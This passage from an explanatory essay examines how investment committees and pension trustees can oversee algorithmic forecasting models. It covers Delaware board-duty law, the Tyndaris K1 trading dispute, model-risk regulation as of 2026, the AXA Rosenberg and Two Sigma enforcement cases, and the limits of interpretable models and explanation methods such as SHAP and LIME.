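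A committee that accepts "3% above the benchmark" without finding out what the figure measures is in a similar position. The figure might be the network's prediction of the return before trading costs, or of one month's return multiplied by twelve. *Van Gorkom* is good authority for asking where a number came from and what it was meant to measure, but weaker authority for requiring directors to follow the whole calculation. The court did not insist on an outside valuation, and if the board had commissioned one from a bank, few directors could have rebuilt the bank's model.

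Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also covers reliance on outside advisers if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Directors therefore do not have to understand an expert's method to rely on the expert. But the statute refers to persons, so it probably does not protect a board that relied on a model's output alone. A report from a chief investment officer who had tested the model would be much more likely to qualify. The Trans Union directors also tried this defence, but it failed because Van Gorkom's talk was not an informed report on which they could reasonably rely.

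Since 1986 Delaware has also allowed companies to waive directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. *Van Gorkom* is therefore less of a financial threat to many boards, though it still describes good practice.

### When courts should defer to a board that used an algorithm

Courts defer to directors on the assumption that the directors made the decision. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that algorithms undermine this assumption. Courts tolerate bad business decisions because someone in a position of responsibility exercised judgment under uncertainty. If board members adopt a system's output without understanding the system or seriously questioning it, there may be no judgment for a court to defer to. Montagnani and Passador would therefore defend deference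 only where algorithms "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". They do not propose new duties, and they accept that directors have never had to do all the work behind a decision themselves.

More documentation will not necessarily improve oversight. Montagnani and Passador worry that procedures like those in the EU's AI Act could turn oversight into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification". A board could receive a long report on how a model works, record in the minutes that it had reviewed the report, and never ask why the model's forecasts were getting worse. Rules that require an explanation for every recommendation could easily lead to this kind of review.

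But their distinction is hard to apply to investment. Suppose a board compares the network's record with the linear score's, limits the network to 2% of the fund and then buys whatever it picks. The network has replaced the board's judgment about individual shares, but the board used its own judgment in deciding whether and how far to trust the network. Boards do the same when they hire an outside fund manager, and courts that defer to one decision have little reason not to defer to the other. The distinction is easier to apply to a board that never asked anything about the system.

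### The Tyndaris dispute

An English court was due to consider some of these questions in 2020. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for VWM, the investment company of the property tycoon Samathur Li Kin-kan. VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. The trades would follow signals from K1, a supercomputer that used news and social media to predict market sentiment. Tyndaris said it had tested K1 extensively, on past data and live. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), trading began in December 2017 and VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion.

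On the morning of February 14, 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. US inflation then came in higher than expected and the index fell. The position hit its stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, after a 1.4% drop. The fund lost $20.5 million, and the index rebounded within hours, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. VWM, which had by then lost about $22 million in total, demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading.

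Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports that VWM counterclaimed for $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Much of the argument concerned the stop-loss. Li said he had understood that K1 would set it each day from conditions such as volatility. Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, denied saying this and claimed he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said in an interview that its designers never meant it to decide stop-losses.

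The issues for trial included how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it, how much human intervention was appropriate and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager. The parties settled in May 2020, and Collyer Bristow notes that this left no UK judgment on any of these points.

A one-page list of which decisions K1 made and which ones people made would have resolved the disagreement about the stop-loss, without anyone having to inspect the inner workings of K1's sentiment model. Simmons & Simmons advise managers to write such a document, covering the type of model, its data, its testing and the degree of human oversight. They also doubt that a court would accept "the computer did it" as a defence, meaning that an AI system's independent decision had broken the chain of causation.

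The dispute is an imperfect guide for pension funds. VWM, the client, complained about what its manager had promised and did not claim a general right to an explanation. If the client had been a pension fund, its members could also have challenged the trustees over what they checked before hiring Tyndaris. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?*, written before the settlement, warned that people who use a tool they do not understand may be liable, along with its developer and vendor.

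However, checking is difficult for outsiders. Marcus Storr, who selected hedge funds for the German firm Feri, told Financial Advisor, "We can't judge the codes." He judged the setup and research capacity instead, which is closer to checking credentials than performance.

English law on the subject remains unsettled. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal statements on new technology, consulted on a draft statement about who is liable when AI causes harm. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 UK Dispute Trends* (2026) describes the draft as a response to perceived uncertainty about when, on what basis and against whom English law imposes liability.

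### What regulators require in late 2026

Much of what regulators have written about AI models is guidance, and most of the binding rules that matter to an investment committee predate the models. The table covers US securities and banking regulators, the European Union and its markets authority ESMA, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and pensions legislation. It also covers IOSCO, which brings together the world's securities regulators, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

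| Text | Binding? | Whom it covers | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Investment Advisers Act | Yes | Investment advisers | Care and loyalty to clients, with no specific duty to explain a model's output |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Testing, monitoring and independent challenge, with interpretability measures as one option |
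| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | Explanations for people affected by certain high-risk uses, which do not include investment recommendations |
| ESMA statement on AI (2024) | No, but it interprets binding rules | Firms that serve retail investors | Management that understands how the firm uses AI, plus testing, records and oversight |
| FCA rules | Yes, though not specific to AI | UK financial firms | Accountable senior managers and adequate controls |
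| UK Pensions Act 1995 | Yes | Trustees of workplace pension schemes | Written investment advice from a suitable person |
| IOSCO guidance on AI (2021) | No | Securities regulators, for the firms they supervise | Testing, monitoring, skilled staff, checks on vendors and disclosure |
| BIS paper on explainability (2025) | No | Financial regulators | Possible trade-offs between explainability and performance, with safeguards |

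The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no special rule for predictive models. In June 2025 it withdrew its 2023 proposal on predictive analytics, which Palkowski discusses as still pending. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, such as an algorithm that steers clients towards the firm's own products, and to keep written policies and records. The SEC can still act under older law, as it did against AXA Rosenberg over a concealed coding error and Two Sigma over weak controls on its models. The US derivatives regulator also relies on existing rules, and its staff advised in 2024 that firms must comply with them whether they build or buy their AI tools.

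Much writing on model risk still relies on SR 11-7, the US bank regulators' guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to national banks the same day. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Pension funds are outside its scope, but a fund could use it as a template for checking models.

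The Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not require an explanation of each output. Validators should examine a model's design and assumptions, and where its theory is hard to assess, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore test the neural network against the linear score without tracing how the network works. It should also compare forecasts with results, monitor the model in use, and submit it to "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough influence to force changes. If a vendor withholds its code, the bank should still learn about the model's design, data and performance.

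The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It would cover the network's forecast but not a language model's memo recommending the same purchase. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the memo, even though a committee is more likely to read it than the validation report.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can require the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. It does not cover models that only recommend investments, so someone refused a loan may be entitled to an explanation that an investment committee is not. The Act originally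 set August 2, 2026 as the date for the main high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest.

Older EU rules require an adviser to explain in writing, before a retail client trades, how the recommendation meets the client's objectives and circumstances. An adviser could write this explanation without knowing what drove the model's forecast. Large pension funds normally count as professional clients, so they do not receive it automatically. ESMA's 2024 statement, which applies these rules to AI, also focuses on retail clients.

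In Britain, the FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. According to Simmons & Simmons's 2019 summary of the FCA's earlier policy statements, a firm's AI systems should be interpretable enough for the firm to understand and explain how it uses them, and boards must take responsibility for that use. A firm could meet this standard by explaining the system's purpose, inputs and limits, without explaining every prediction.

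In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues question whether regulators should always require explainability. Existing guidance on models often requires it only implicitly, and complex AI models may not be able to meet that requirement. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if firms assess the risks and manage them with safeguards such as human oversight and close monitoring.

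Section 36 of the Pensions Act 1995 requires UK pension trustees to obtain and consider proper advice before investing, and the adviser must give or confirm that advice in writing. The adviser must be authorised to give it or, where the law requires no authorisation, be someone the trustees reasonably believe to have the right knowledge and experience. A consultant may use the neural network to prepare the advice, but a person must still give or confirm it.

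## Models whose workings can be read

A consultant who signs advice based on a model can check the calculation only if a person can follow it. Three tests show how far a person can do so: whether she can work out the output by hand, whether each part of the model has a meaning, and whether she can predict how changing an input will affect the output.

A model can pass one test and fail another. Each term in a 300-term formula may have a clear meaning, but committee members won't add them all up before a meeting. Anyone with a calculator can evaluate the image classifier's feature built from powers of pixel values, but they won't know what the result represents.

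*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories to sort methods that people regard as interpretable. It classes decision trees as "simulatable", because a person can work through them, and linear and additive models as "decomposable", because their parts make sense separately. The third category, algorithmic transparency, includes methods that forecast from the most similar past cases. For a committee, it matters more whether members can foresee the effect of a change in the inputs, because the inputs will change while the fund holds the investment.

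### A linear score, term by term

Suppose staff rebuild the earlier linear score, with debt in place of profitability, and apply it to another company:

$$\text{forecast} = 0.5 + 1.0 \times \text{cheapness} - 0.6 \times \text{debt} + 0.8 \times \text{momentum}$$

The company scores 2 standard deviations above average for cheapness, 1 above for debt and 0.5 below for momentum. The forecast starts at 0.5%, adds 2.0 points for cheapness, and subtracts 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for momentum, which gives 1.5% above the benchmark.

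Cheapness adds 2.0 points to the forecast, twice as much as debt and momentum together subtract, so members should spend most of their time on whether the company is really that cheap. For example, last year's earnings might include a one-off gain from selling a building. If removing that gain cut the cheapness score to 0.5, the forecast would fall to zero and the case for buying would disappear. The debt score would have to rise from 1 to 3.5, or the momentum score fall from −0.5 to about −2.4, to have the same effect.

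The constant is also worth questioning, because it supplies a third of the forecast and is the same for every company. Since the scores average zero, the formula predicts that the average company will beat the benchmark by 0.5%. That is possible if the benchmark is weighted towards large companies and small ones do better. But if the benchmark holds the same companies in equal amounts, they cannot beat it on average, and every forecast is half a percentage point too high.

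Changing one input at a time can mislead when a single event changes several inputs. If the share price jumps, cheapness might fall from 2 to 1 while momentum rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Someone who looked only at the weight on cheapness would expect the forecast to drop to 0.5%, but the rise in momentum offsets most of that drop, so the forecast is 1.3%. A committee that plans to sell after a price rise should therefore ask staff to recalculate the whole score.

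### Curves, trees and rules

A linear score treats every extra unit of debt as equally harmful. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that debt can do little harm up to some level and a great deal beyond it:

$$\text{forecast} = a + f_1(\text{cheapness}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{momentum})$$

Members can read one value off each of three charts and add these values to the constant $a$. The charts don't show interactions between inputs, such as debt doing more harm to cheap companies than to expensive ones. A builder can add a term for a pair of inputs, but each pair needs its own two-way chart, and with 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs.

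A shallow decision tree sorts companies into groups using a few yes-or-no questions. Its forecast for a company is the average return of past companies in the same group. With three questions in a row, there are at most eight groups. Staff can report how many past companies are in each group, which is useful because an average over 12 companies is much less reliable than an average over 1,200.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies sets the forecast. Each rule is easy to read, but it covers only the companies that no earlier rule has matched, so members have to read the list from the top.

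The table applies an invented model of each type to the same company, then raises its debt score from 1 to 2.

| Model | Forecast for this company | If the debt score rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.5% | Falls to 0.9% |
| Additive model | 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.5% | Falls to 0.3%, because the debt curve reads −1.5 at a score of 2 |
| Shallow tree | Cheapness above 1? Yes. Debt above 1.5? No. Past average: 1.8% | Falls to −0.4%, the past average for cheap companies with more debt |
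| Rule list | "If debt is above 2.5, −1%" does not apply. "Otherwise, if cheapness is above 1.5, 1.6%" does | Stays at 1.6% |

The models would all have recommended the share, but they differ in how more debt would affect its forecast. Members can see this difference before they vote and ask which effect the past data support. They can also see that the tree's forecast drops by 2.2 points when the debt score crosses 1.5, although nobody can measure a company's debt precisely enough to distinguish 1.49 from 1.51. Staff who use a tree should say how close the company is to the nearest threshold.

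Small models can take longer to build. Ordinary decision-tree software chooses a tree's questions one at a time and never revises earlier choices, whereas one method that Billa and colleagues tested searches for a provably optimal small tree. They found that methods designed to produce compact models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra computing time matters little to an investment committee that revisits its model once a year, though the models may also be less accurate.

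### A neural network with a readable last step

Three inputs leave out most of what investors know about a company. The Consensus-Bottleneck Asset Pricing Model, a network that Kim and colleagues first drafted in 2025, uses far more and is built around analysts' expectations. Its first stage estimates nine measures of analysts' views, including expected earnings per share and how much the analysts disagree. It makes these estimates from 114 facts about the company and a compressed summary of 123 economic indicators, without using the analysts' actual figures as inputs. The last stage, which is linear, turns the nine estimates into a forecast of the share's return over the next year.

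Everything the network extracts has to pass through a bottleneck of nine numbers. Kim and colleagues kept the last stage linear because a second network would have added a second black box.

Training minimises a combination of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{return}} + \lambda L_{\text{analysts}}$$

The first term is the squared error in the return forecasts. The second adds up the squared errors in the nine estimates, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, the network still produces nine numbers, but it isn't trained to match them to analysts' views, so their names are meaningless. Kim and colleagues used this version as their benchmark.

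Their data cover 4,683 US companies from January 1994 to December 2023. They trained the model on a growing stretch of history and tested it on later data. The portfolio results imply a test of about 120 months, including the 2020 downturn. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the out-of-sample R² was 10.46%, against 7.63% for the benchmark. Each month they also formed a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.44, against 1.10 for the benchmark. They tried ten positive values of $\lambda$, and 0.3 gave the best result on both measures, so those figures may overstate the model's performance. But all ten values gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the benchmark, which suggests that the bottleneck did not hurt performance.

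Kim and colleagues' R² of 10% is not comparable to the 1% that counts as good for monthly returns. They forecast annual returns, and they measure R² against a naive forecast of zero instead of the past average. Shares have usually earned more than government bills, so a model can get part of its R² just by predicting a positive return.

The portfolio would also be hard for many pension funds to copy. Turnover was about 60% a month, although Kim and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold after trading costs. A fund that may not sell short could buy only the top tenth of shares, which earned about 1.3% a month, less than the gap of about 2.3% between the top and bottom tenths.

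If a forecast is high mainly because the model estimates that analysts expect strong earnings, staff can compare that estimate with analysts' actual expectations. They cannot make this check with an ordinary network. However, the first stage remains opaque, and Kim and colleagues call the design only partially interpretable.

The nine numbers also match their names less closely than they appear to. With $\lambda$ at 1, the model's estimates explained 71% of the variation in analysts' earnings forecasts, but an average of only 24% across the nine measures. For changes in analysts' recommendations, the estimates were less accurate than guessing zero every time. A version trained only to match the analysts reached an average of 30%, so training the network to forecast returns makes the estimates match their names less well. The match was weaker still at the lower settings of $\lambda$, where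 the return forecasts were best. A committee that uses such a model should ask how well each number measures what its name describes, and disregard any explanation that relies on a number that measures it poorly.

### Forecasts from a list of past cases

Committee members often argue from precedent, asking when conditions last looked like this and what happened next. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, turn that habit into a forecasting method. It works in five steps:

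1. Describe today's conditions with a set of inputs, and describe every past month in the same way.
2. Calculate how relevant each past month is to today.
3. Set the relevance of months below a cutoff to zero, then convert relevance into weights that add up to one.
4. Multiply what happened after each month by its weight, and add up the results.
5. Repeat this with other inputs and cutoffs. Then either keep the version whose weights line up best with past outcomes or, as in later work, average the versions and give the better ones more influence.

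Relevance combines how similar a past month is to today with how unusual both of them are:

$$r_{it} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(x_i, x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(x_i, \bar{x}) + d(x_t, \bar{x})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ describes the past month, $x_t$ describes today, $\bar{x}$ is the average month, and $d$ is a squared distance that allows for correlations among the inputs. With a single standardised input, the formula simplifies to $r_{it} = x_i \times x_t$. Suppose market volatility is now 2 standard deviations above average. A past month at 2 has a relevance of 4, a month at 3 has 6, and a calm month at −1 has −2. With 101 months in the sample and no cutoff, their weights are about 5%, 7% and −1%.

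The month at 3 gets more weight than the month that matches today exactly, which may surprise members who take "relevant" to mean "similar". Czasonis and colleagues justify this by arguing that unusual observations carry more information. They also prove that the method gives the same forecast as ordinary linear regression when every month and every input is included. A committee could therefore read that forecast either as a sum of weighted inputs or as a list of weighted past months.

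*A Transparent Alternative to Neural Networks with an Application to Predicting Volatility* (2024), by the same three authors, forecasts how much the S&P 500 would fluctuate from day to day over the next quarter. It uses 14 inputs, with a forecast made each month from December 1999 to September 2023. For the quarter after January 2008, the method predicted daily volatility of 1.3%, and the actual figure was 1.4%. The most relevant past months were October 1987, with a weight of 5%, and October 1990 and November 1987, with 3% each. A committee member could object that computerised selling worsened the 1987 crash and that markets have changed since, and staff could rerun the forecast without the 1987 months. Czasonis and colleagues add that a list of precedents can reveal a data error in a month that matters to the forecast.

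The method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with actual volatility, close to the 0.54 of the best of four neural networks. This is weak support for using the method to pick shares. Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns, because turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months. The people who ran the test had also developed the method.

A person also could not reproduce one of these forecasts by hand. Each blends 115 smaller forecasts, 100 of which use combinations of inputs and cutoffs drawn at random from more than 16,000 possibilities. For January 2008, the three most heavily weighted precedents had a combined 11% of the weight, and the rest was spread over more than 200 other months. The list of precedents is accurate, but a committee that sees only the top three sees a small part of the calculation.

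*Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (2024) presents a way to rewrite machine-learning forecasts of the economy as sums of contributions from each past observation. A committee could therefore ask for the precedents behind a neural network's forecast too, although Czasonis and colleagues argue that neural networks hide the effect of each past observation. The committee might learn, for example, that the network treats 2008 as similar to today, but not necessarily why.

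### When a readable model misleads

The weights in a linear model are hard to interpret when its inputs overlap. Suppose a model measures cheapness by both price relative to earnings and price relative to book value, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.95. Weights of 1 and 0 then give nearly the same forecasts as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or even 3 and −2. For example, a company that scores 2 on both measures gets 2 points under all three. These versions fit the data almost equally well, so another year of returns might move the model from one to another. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated.

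A member who saw the weight of −2 might conclude that the model avoids shares that are cheap relative to book value, when it favours shares that are cheap on both measures. The versions give different results only when a company's scores on the two measures differ. If the company scores 2 on earnings and 1 on book value, weights of 3 and −2 give 4 points, and equal weights give 1.5. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2025) warn in *Relevance-Based Importance* that the usual statistic for judging an input's importance in a regression is also hard to interpret when inputs overlap. The simplest remedy is to combine overlapping inputs into one score before estimating the weights.

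A linear model can also be too long to read easily. If it has 300 inputs, the five largest terms may account for only a small part of the forecast. A page that lists only those five is a summary, and members have to trust whoever wrote it. Builders can shorten a model with lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. But when two inputs overlap, lasso may keep one and drop the other largely by chance, so a missing input isn't necessarily unimportant.

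Even a short model with stable weights can be useless. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) tested five trading patterns on 100 US shares from 2015 to 2024. Every trade had to follow from a hypothesis in plain language, for example that large institutions were accumulating a share. A learning program then chose which patterns to trade. The system earned 0.55% a year over 34 test periods, with a p-value of 0.34, so the result could easily be due to luck. It made money in the volatile markets after 2020 and lost slightly before then.

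### What reading would have missed at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

A committee usually reads a description of a model, but the fund trades on computer code, which may differ from that description. AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a three-part model. One part rated companies on earnings and valuation, another estimated risks such as exposure to a single industry or country, and an optimiser balanced the two to recommend a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), an order that the firm's co-founder settled without admitting or denying its findings, describes what went wrong.

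In April 2007 two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimiser. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5% could therefore enter the calculation as 0.05 instead of 5, and the optimiser gave too little weight to risks common to many shares. The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million.

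The model's design was sound, so nobody could have found the error by reading about it. An employee discovered the error in June 2009, when he compared the existing risk model with a planned replacement and got unexpected results. Rosenberg told those who knew to keep quiet. Clients were already complaining that they held too much in certain industries, and the firm blamed their poor returns on market volatility.

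Being able to predict the effect of a change would have helped only if someone had then run the code to check. For example, doubling the estimated risk of oil shares should have made the optimiser buy fewer of them. If holdings had hardly changed, staff would have known that something was wrong.

If a model is small enough, a committee member can check the software's output by hand. If software read the debt weight in the linear score as 0.006 instead of 0.6, it would report a forecast of 2.1%, and a member who worked out 1.5% on paper would notice the difference. Nobody can do that for an optimiser that balances hundreds of shares. Checking one requires an independent person with access to the code, and at AXA Rosenberg only the co-founder and a small group around him could see all of it. When three of the firm's companies settled with the SEC in February 2011, they agreed to hire an independent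 consultant with expertise in quantitative investing, according to NYU's *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases.

AXA Rosenberg's investment committee approved the correction for US portfolios in September 2009. The SEC found that some members did not know about the error, or that the changes were meant to fix it. They would have needed a stated rationale for the changes, covering what the error was, when it began, and what it had cost clients.

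The problem at Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, was control over who could alter its models. The SEC found that employees had identified weaknesses in some models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. It also found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

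The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Two Sigma employee Jian Wu altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The complaint says that he told the firm the models produced original forecasts, when his changes made them largely copy its other models, and that he collected millions of dollars in extra pay. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges.

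Copied forecasts do damage even when the originals are good, because the firm counts the same view several times and trades too heavily on it. The gain that Scherer calculates from pooling ten independent views disappears if the ten are copies. Someone who read only one altered model might have found nothing odd about its forecasts. Comparing all the models' forecasts would have been more likely to expose the copying.

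Access controls could have stopped the changes earlier. A firm can require a second person to approve every change to a live model, keep a log that the developer cannot edit, and check automatically that the version in use is the approved one. Without reading code, committee members can ask who can change the model, who last changed it, and whether anyone who doesn't report to that person has rerun it since.

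## Explanations computed after an opaque prediction

Anyone who can rerun an opaque model can learn something about why it made a forecast, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They change the inputs, record how the forecast changes and summarise the pattern. This summary is an after-the-fact explanation, computed separately from the prediction. Local explanations cover a single forecast, and global ones cover the model's general behaviour. Many of these methods need no access to the model's code, so a fund could use them on a vendor's secret model if the vendor let it submit its own inputs. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) caution in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such an explanation may not match the true reason for a prediction.

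### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

The best-known method, SHAP, divides a forecast among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member adds.

Suppose the neural network that forecast 3% for the example company has only two inputs, cheapness and momentum. Staff calculate its forecast for each combination:

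| Inputs used | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Cheapness only | 2% |
| Momentum only | −1% |
| Both | 3% |

"Cheapness only" means that staff enter the company's real cheapness score and average the network's forecasts over many possible momentum scores.

An input's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after the other one. Cheapness adds 2 percentage points if it comes first (from 0% to 2%) and 4 if it comes after momentum (from −1% to 3%), so SHAP assigns it the average, (2 + 4)/2 = 3 points. Momentum subtracts 1 point if it comes first and adds 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The two values add up to the 3% forecast.

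For any number of inputs, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the credit for input $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast using only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half.

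The number of combinations doubles with every extra input. A model with 18 inputs has 262,144, and one with several hundred has far too many to calculate. Software therefore estimates the credits from a sample of combinations, or uses a faster exact method that works only for decision trees.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit for a forecast among its inputs that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the forecast and the starting value, and a missing input must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its credit must not fall. The proof requires a method for calculating forecasts with inputs missing, but it does not establish which method to use.

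### What "momentum: 0" leaves out

A committee paper might report these results as "cheapness: +3, momentum: 0". Members would probably conclude that the network ignored momentum, although the forecast would fall from 3% to 2% without it. If the committee buys only when a forecast is at least 2.5%, it would buy this share only because of momentum. A member who distrusts momentum investing might vote for the share, believing that the recommendation depends only on its price.

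Momentum's SHAP value of zero also obscures an interaction between the two inputs. Separately, cheapness raises the forecast by 2 points and momentum lowers it by 1, but together they raise it by 3, which is 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits those 2 points equally, so cheapness gets 2 + 1 = 3 and momentum gets −1 + 1 = 0. Staff can calculate the interaction separately and report it.

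A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a change in momentum would be harmless. The 2% forecast is an average over many momentum scores, and the forecast for a company whose price has just collapsed could be much lower. To find out, staff would have to enter that momentum score and run the network again.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a starker example. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the output is always 1. When it is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. If both inputs are 1, the first determines the output, but its SHAP score is 0 because SHAP averages a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 0.25. The second input scores 0.25, although changing it would leave the output at 1.

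Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the usual SHAP scores are flawed and can mislead decision-makers. One defence of the scores is that the second input in a two-input example does carry information, since someone who knew neither input would raise their estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25 after learning it. But a committee deciding on one company usually wants to know what would change that company's forecast, and the scores don't show this.

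### A local line, an average curve and a simpler copy

LIME approximates the network around one forecast with a short linear formula. It creates many variations of the company's data, runs the network on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the company's actual data. Members can read the formula as they would a linear score, but it applies only to companies much like this one.

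The result can depend on how far the variations spread. In the earlier decision tree, the forecast for cheap companies drops from 1.8% to −0.4% when the debt score passes 1.5. For a cheap company with a debt score of 1, if the variations run only from 0.75 to 1.25, every forecast is 1.8% and LIME shows no effect from debt. If they spread evenly from 0 to 2 and are weighted equally, the fitted line falls by about 1.2 percentage points per point of debt score. Neither result shows the sudden drop at 1.5.

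A partial dependence plot shows the average effect of one input across all companies. Staff set every company's momentum to −2 and average the network's forecasts, then repeat for −1, 0 and so on, and join the averages into a curve. If momentum raises forecasts for cheap companies and lowers them equally for expensive ones, the curve can be flat even though momentum affects both groups' forecasts. An individual conditional expectation plot has a separate line for each company, so it would show the difference.

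CFA Institute offers open-source Python code that applies SHAP, LIME and both kinds of plot to one model. The model is an ensemble of decision trees, tested over 100 months, that uses Bloomberg data on factor returns (the returns from favouring shares with a characteristic such as cheapness). Analysts could use the code to compare explanations of the same forecasts before relying on any of those explanations.

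A surrogate is a simpler model that staff train to imitate the opaque one. For example, they could fit a shallow decision tree to the opaque model's forecasts for 3,000 companies and measure how closely the tree reproduces them. A close match on average can still hide large errors for the companies the fund buys. If it buys only the 30 highest-ranked companies, a tree that matches the model on the other 2,970 could misstate the model's forecasts for all 30.

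### Changes that would reverse a recommendation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. CFA Institute's example is a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A committee that requires a forecast of at least 2% could ask how far cheapness would have to fall for the network's 3% forecast to drop below that level. Staff can confirm the answer by rerunning the network once with the changed input, so a counterfactual is easier to check than a SHAP score.

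But there are usually many such changes, and some could not happen without changing other inputs too. A jump in the share price would change both cheapness and momentum, as it did for the linear score. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the company. Even if a lower debt score would raise the forecast, paying off debt might not improve the share's return.

### Two methods, one forecast

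Explanation methods can give different results even for a model that anyone can read. The linear score with debt had weights of 1.0 for cheapness, −0.6 for debt and 0.8 for momentum, and the company scored 2, 1 and −0.5. A method that measures how the forecast responds to small changes returns the weights, so it gives momentum a positive sign and a larger effect than debt. SHAP multiplies each weight by the company's distance from the average, so it gives momentum −0.4, a smaller effect than debt's −0.6. Both results are correct, because stronger momentum would raise the forecast and the company's weak momentum lowered it.

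Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method's ranking of the inputs tended to reverse the other's.

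Methods agreed more often on which inputs belonged in the top five, but with only seven inputs, any two such lists must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger for loan applicants, who had 20 inputs each, and stronger still for news articles, where every word was an input. Explanations of a stock model with several hundred inputs may therefore also disagree strongly. But LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

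Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Garouani and colleagues note that the field lacks standard measures for comparing explanations. An analyst who wants a purchase approved could therefore run several methods and show the committee the most persuasive result. Staff can prevent this by choosing the method before seeing its results.

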